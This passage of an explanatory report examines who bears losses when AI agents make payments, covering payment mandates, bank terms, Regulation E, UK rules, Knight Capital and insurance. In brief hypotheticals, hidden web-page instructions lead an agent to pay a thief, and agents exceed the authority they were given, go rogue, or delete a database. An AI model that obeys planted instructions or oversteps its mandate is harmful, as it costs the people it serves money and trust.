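- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user sees before paying. The shop signs the list of goods and the price, and the user then signs the same list.
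- An intent mandate covers purchases made while the user is away. The user signs the conditions in advance, and the agent may buy whatever meets them.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

A signed cart is strong evidence of what the user agreed to buy. If the user approved blue shoes and received red ones, the shop is at fault, but if the user approved red shoes by mistake, the shop has a good defence. With an intent mandate, what the user agreed to is easier to dispute because the user never saw the goods. AP2 supplies evidence in both cases, but who pays depends on the card network's rules and the law.

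For the printer orders, the finance director would have signed an intent mandate to buy printer stock for up to $5,000 per order. All eight purchases would have matched it, as they did the delegation token, although the firm could still have complained about the worthless toner. Google's 2025 format let a user require refundable goods and name the permitted sellers, which would have stopped the orders. It had no separate field for total spending, so another system would have had to enforce a $10,000 cap.

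A card network could be that system. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The network sees purchases at every shop, so it could enforce the limit on total spending. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, has the agent sign its requests so a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot.

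These schemes make it easier to show which agent made a purchase. They help less in establishing whether the cardholder took part in it, which is the traditional test under the networks' fraud rules. A cardholder who set a goal on Monday and was asleep when the agent paid on Tuesday could plausibly say that they took part or that they didn't.

Agents already make such purchases. According to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026), an agent bought a book in March with a live Visa credential and no manual input from the customer. Banco Santander called it Europe's first live payment handled from start to finish by an agent. Callsign sells identity checks to banks, so it has an interest in telling them that agents already make payments. The purchase was successful, so it did not test what happens when a customer wants the money back.

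Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes recording who is liable before an agent acts. It compares an agent's payment to a withdrawal from another bank's cash machine. The banks check the card and the account before the machine pays out, and settle with each other later from the record. Erik P wants an agent's action to go ahead only after similar checks, including proof that consent is still current and a signed statement of who is liable. This would prevent much of the later argument over who pays, but someone would have to agree to be named as liable, and a developer would probably try to name the customer.

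### Banks that put the loss on customers

Large US banks began to restrict outside agents in October 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, but customers can still give some services read-only access. Bank of America said its limits would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents until it has built its own tools to protect customers.

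The banks say they cannot tell whose instructions an agent is following. One executive told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that the bank struggled to tell agents its customers had authorised from ones that had gone rogue. Most of the article's sources are unnamed, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, notes that nobody has verified the most alarming claims.

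Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could move idle cash from current accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the US, into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year.

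Some banks have also rewritten their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that from 24 November the bank may treat requests sent through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". Citi's new terms go further and leave the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from the three banks named in its title.

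Such terms let a bank treat every request from an agent as the customer's own, so it does not need to establish who authorised the request. The bank then has less reason to pay for better identification, although it is better placed than most customers to build it.

### How far US law allows this

Beliūnas argues that under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, sharing a password transfers liability to the customer. Customers normally owe at most $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft, even if they were careless. But this protection covers only unauthorised transfers. Under the official commentary, customers who give someone else access are fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

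The result for agents depends on what went wrong. Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to an account with $5,000 in it:

| Event | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request and pays $900 to the wrong hotel | The customer bears the loss, because the agent exceeded the authority the customer gave it |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's provider and takes $5,000 | The customer has a strong claim to a refund, because the customer never gave the thief access |
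| Hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to send $5,000 to a thief | Unclear: the customer gave the agent access, but a thief caused the payment by fraud |

The commentary is also hard to apply to agents because it is about giving access to another person, a term that includes companies in the regulation. A bank can say that a customer who uses a company's hosted agent has given the company access. If the agent runs on the customer's own laptop, there may be no other person, and the bank would have to argue that the customer made the payment using the agent as a tool.

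A contract cannot take away the rights that Regulation E gives. The underlying statute also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Terms like Citi's are therefore most open to challenge in the second case, where a thief has stolen the login. The purchasing firm could not rely on these protections, because the regulation covers only consumers.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. Regulators are now examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is one of the states doing so, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

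A company can supply good controls and still leave the customer with the loss. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the US trading app Robinhood offers accounts for agents that keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a switch to turn the agent off, but the customer carries the risk. A customer who puts $2,000 in such an account can lose the $2,000, but not the rest of their money. The controls reduce the amount at stake, while Robinhood's terms determine who pays for a loss.

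### Banks in the UK and Canada

Five large UK banks also moved to block agents from customer accounts in November 2026. UK banks have less freedom than US banks to leave customers with the loss. The UK has kept its own version of Article 72. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, when fraudsters trick them into making a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Customers who are grossly negligent can lose this protection.

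A UK bank that let an agent make transfers might therefore have to pay for frauds against the agent. But the reimbursement rules are about deceiving a person. If a fraudster deceives the agent with hidden web page text that the customer never sees, the bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. A bank that blocks agents avoids having to test that argument before an ombudsman or court.

Some of Canada's largest banks have also barred outside agents from online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). Customers whose agents get past such a block may lose some rights because they have broken the bank's terms.

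### Knight Capital

Stock markets have had decades of experience with software that spends money quickly. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest US share traders, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, later set out what happened:

1. Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to the market. The software ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven.
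2. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. The update reused a setting that had once turned this function on.
3. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones. It had originally stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count.
4. When the market opened, the eighth server began to process 212 customer orders. Because the old function no longer knew when to stop, it sent millions of orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

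Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

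The printer orders involved a similar mistake on a much smaller scale, since each order looked normal and nothing enforced a total. The SEC's market access rule addresses this problem by requiring brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or the broker itself, and to reject orders that appear to be errors or duplicates. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 in the SEC's first case under the rule.

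That penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight was certain to bear the losses from its own trading, which gave it a strong reason to be careful, but it still left out a fairly cheap check. Knowing who would pay therefore did not prevent the accident. This supports making limits a separate duty, although the market access rule was already in force and Knight had not complied with it.

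### What trading has that agents lack

Nobody had to investigate who owed the money, because Knight was a licensed broker and each order identified it as the sender. The exchanges had their own records, so Knight could not have hidden the trades by deleting its logs. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved the most, and Knight had to honour the rest. A clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees that trades go through, would have protected the other traders if Knight had failed. Knight nearly did fail, and needed $400 million from investors within days.

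The case was also easy because no outsider had attacked Knight. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, was harder. Regulators spent months putting together records from different markets. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, had contributed to the crash by placing fake orders, but US prosecutors did not charge him until 2015. In July 2012 the SEC responded to the crash by ordering exchanges to build a single record of all orders, but firms began submitting data to that record only in 2020.

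EU law goes further than US law in requiring firms to identify the software behind a trade. When a firm reports a trade, it has to say which person or algorithm made the investment decision. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. High-speed traders must also keep records of their orders for five years, ten times the six-month minimum for logs in the EU AI Act.

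An agent that buys toner operates with almost none of these safeguards. Its owner needs no licence or minimum capital. The order goes straight to a supplier, so no exchange keeps an independent record and no clearing house guarantees payment. A card network is the closest equivalent, because it identifies both sides' banks, keeps its own records and makes one bank pay the other. Much of what made attribution easy at Knight would therefore be available when an agent pays by card, but not when it deletes a database or sends a false tip to the police.

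### Insurance for losses that agents cause

Insurance could pay when a principal can't, but an ordinary business policy may not cover the printer orders. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, so it would not help a firm that spent its own money on worthless toner. A crime policy might, though US courts have disagreed about whether such policies cover payments an employee makes because of a fraudulent email. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the insurer Travelers pay after an employee of American Tooling Center sent about $834,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the oil company Apache in a similar case in 2016. An insurer could cite the Apache case if a web page deceived the firm's agent.

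Some insurers have started to exclude AI more explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. This exclusion would remove cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI. A firm whose insurer adopts both could lose cover for AI-related claims as it starts to rely on agents.

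Other companies sell the cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began to offer cover through the Lloyd's market in London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, insures agents and publishes AIUC-1, a standard that auditors test agents against. The standard includes logging and restrictions on tool calls, so this insurer does ask for some of the supporting duties, although such cover is still a small part of the market.

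Erik P expects insurers to demand more. He writes that insurers in aviation, car-making and industry already require proof of who is responsible and what controls exist, because they could not otherwise price the risk. He cites no policy wording and has patent applications in related technology, but the economic argument is sound. With a 5% yearly chance of attack, the $10,000 cap reduces the expected loss by $1,500 a year, so an insurer could lower the firm's annual premium by up to that amount if it keeps the cap.

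An insurer has reason to want logs even though they would not reduce the chance of an attack, because after paying a claim it can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. To recover money from the agent's developer, the purchasing firm's insurer would need a record of what the agent had read and which version of the model was running.

Insurance against hacking shows how such conditions can work. Many insurers ask applicants whether they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the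 policy.

The threat of losing cover gives a firm a strong reason to keep the controls it has promised. But if an insurer cancels the policy of a firm that can't pay its debts, the people the firm harmed get nothing. Under compulsory car insurance, the insurer often has to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the driver who broke the policy's conditions. A law requiring insurance for agents would need a similar rule.
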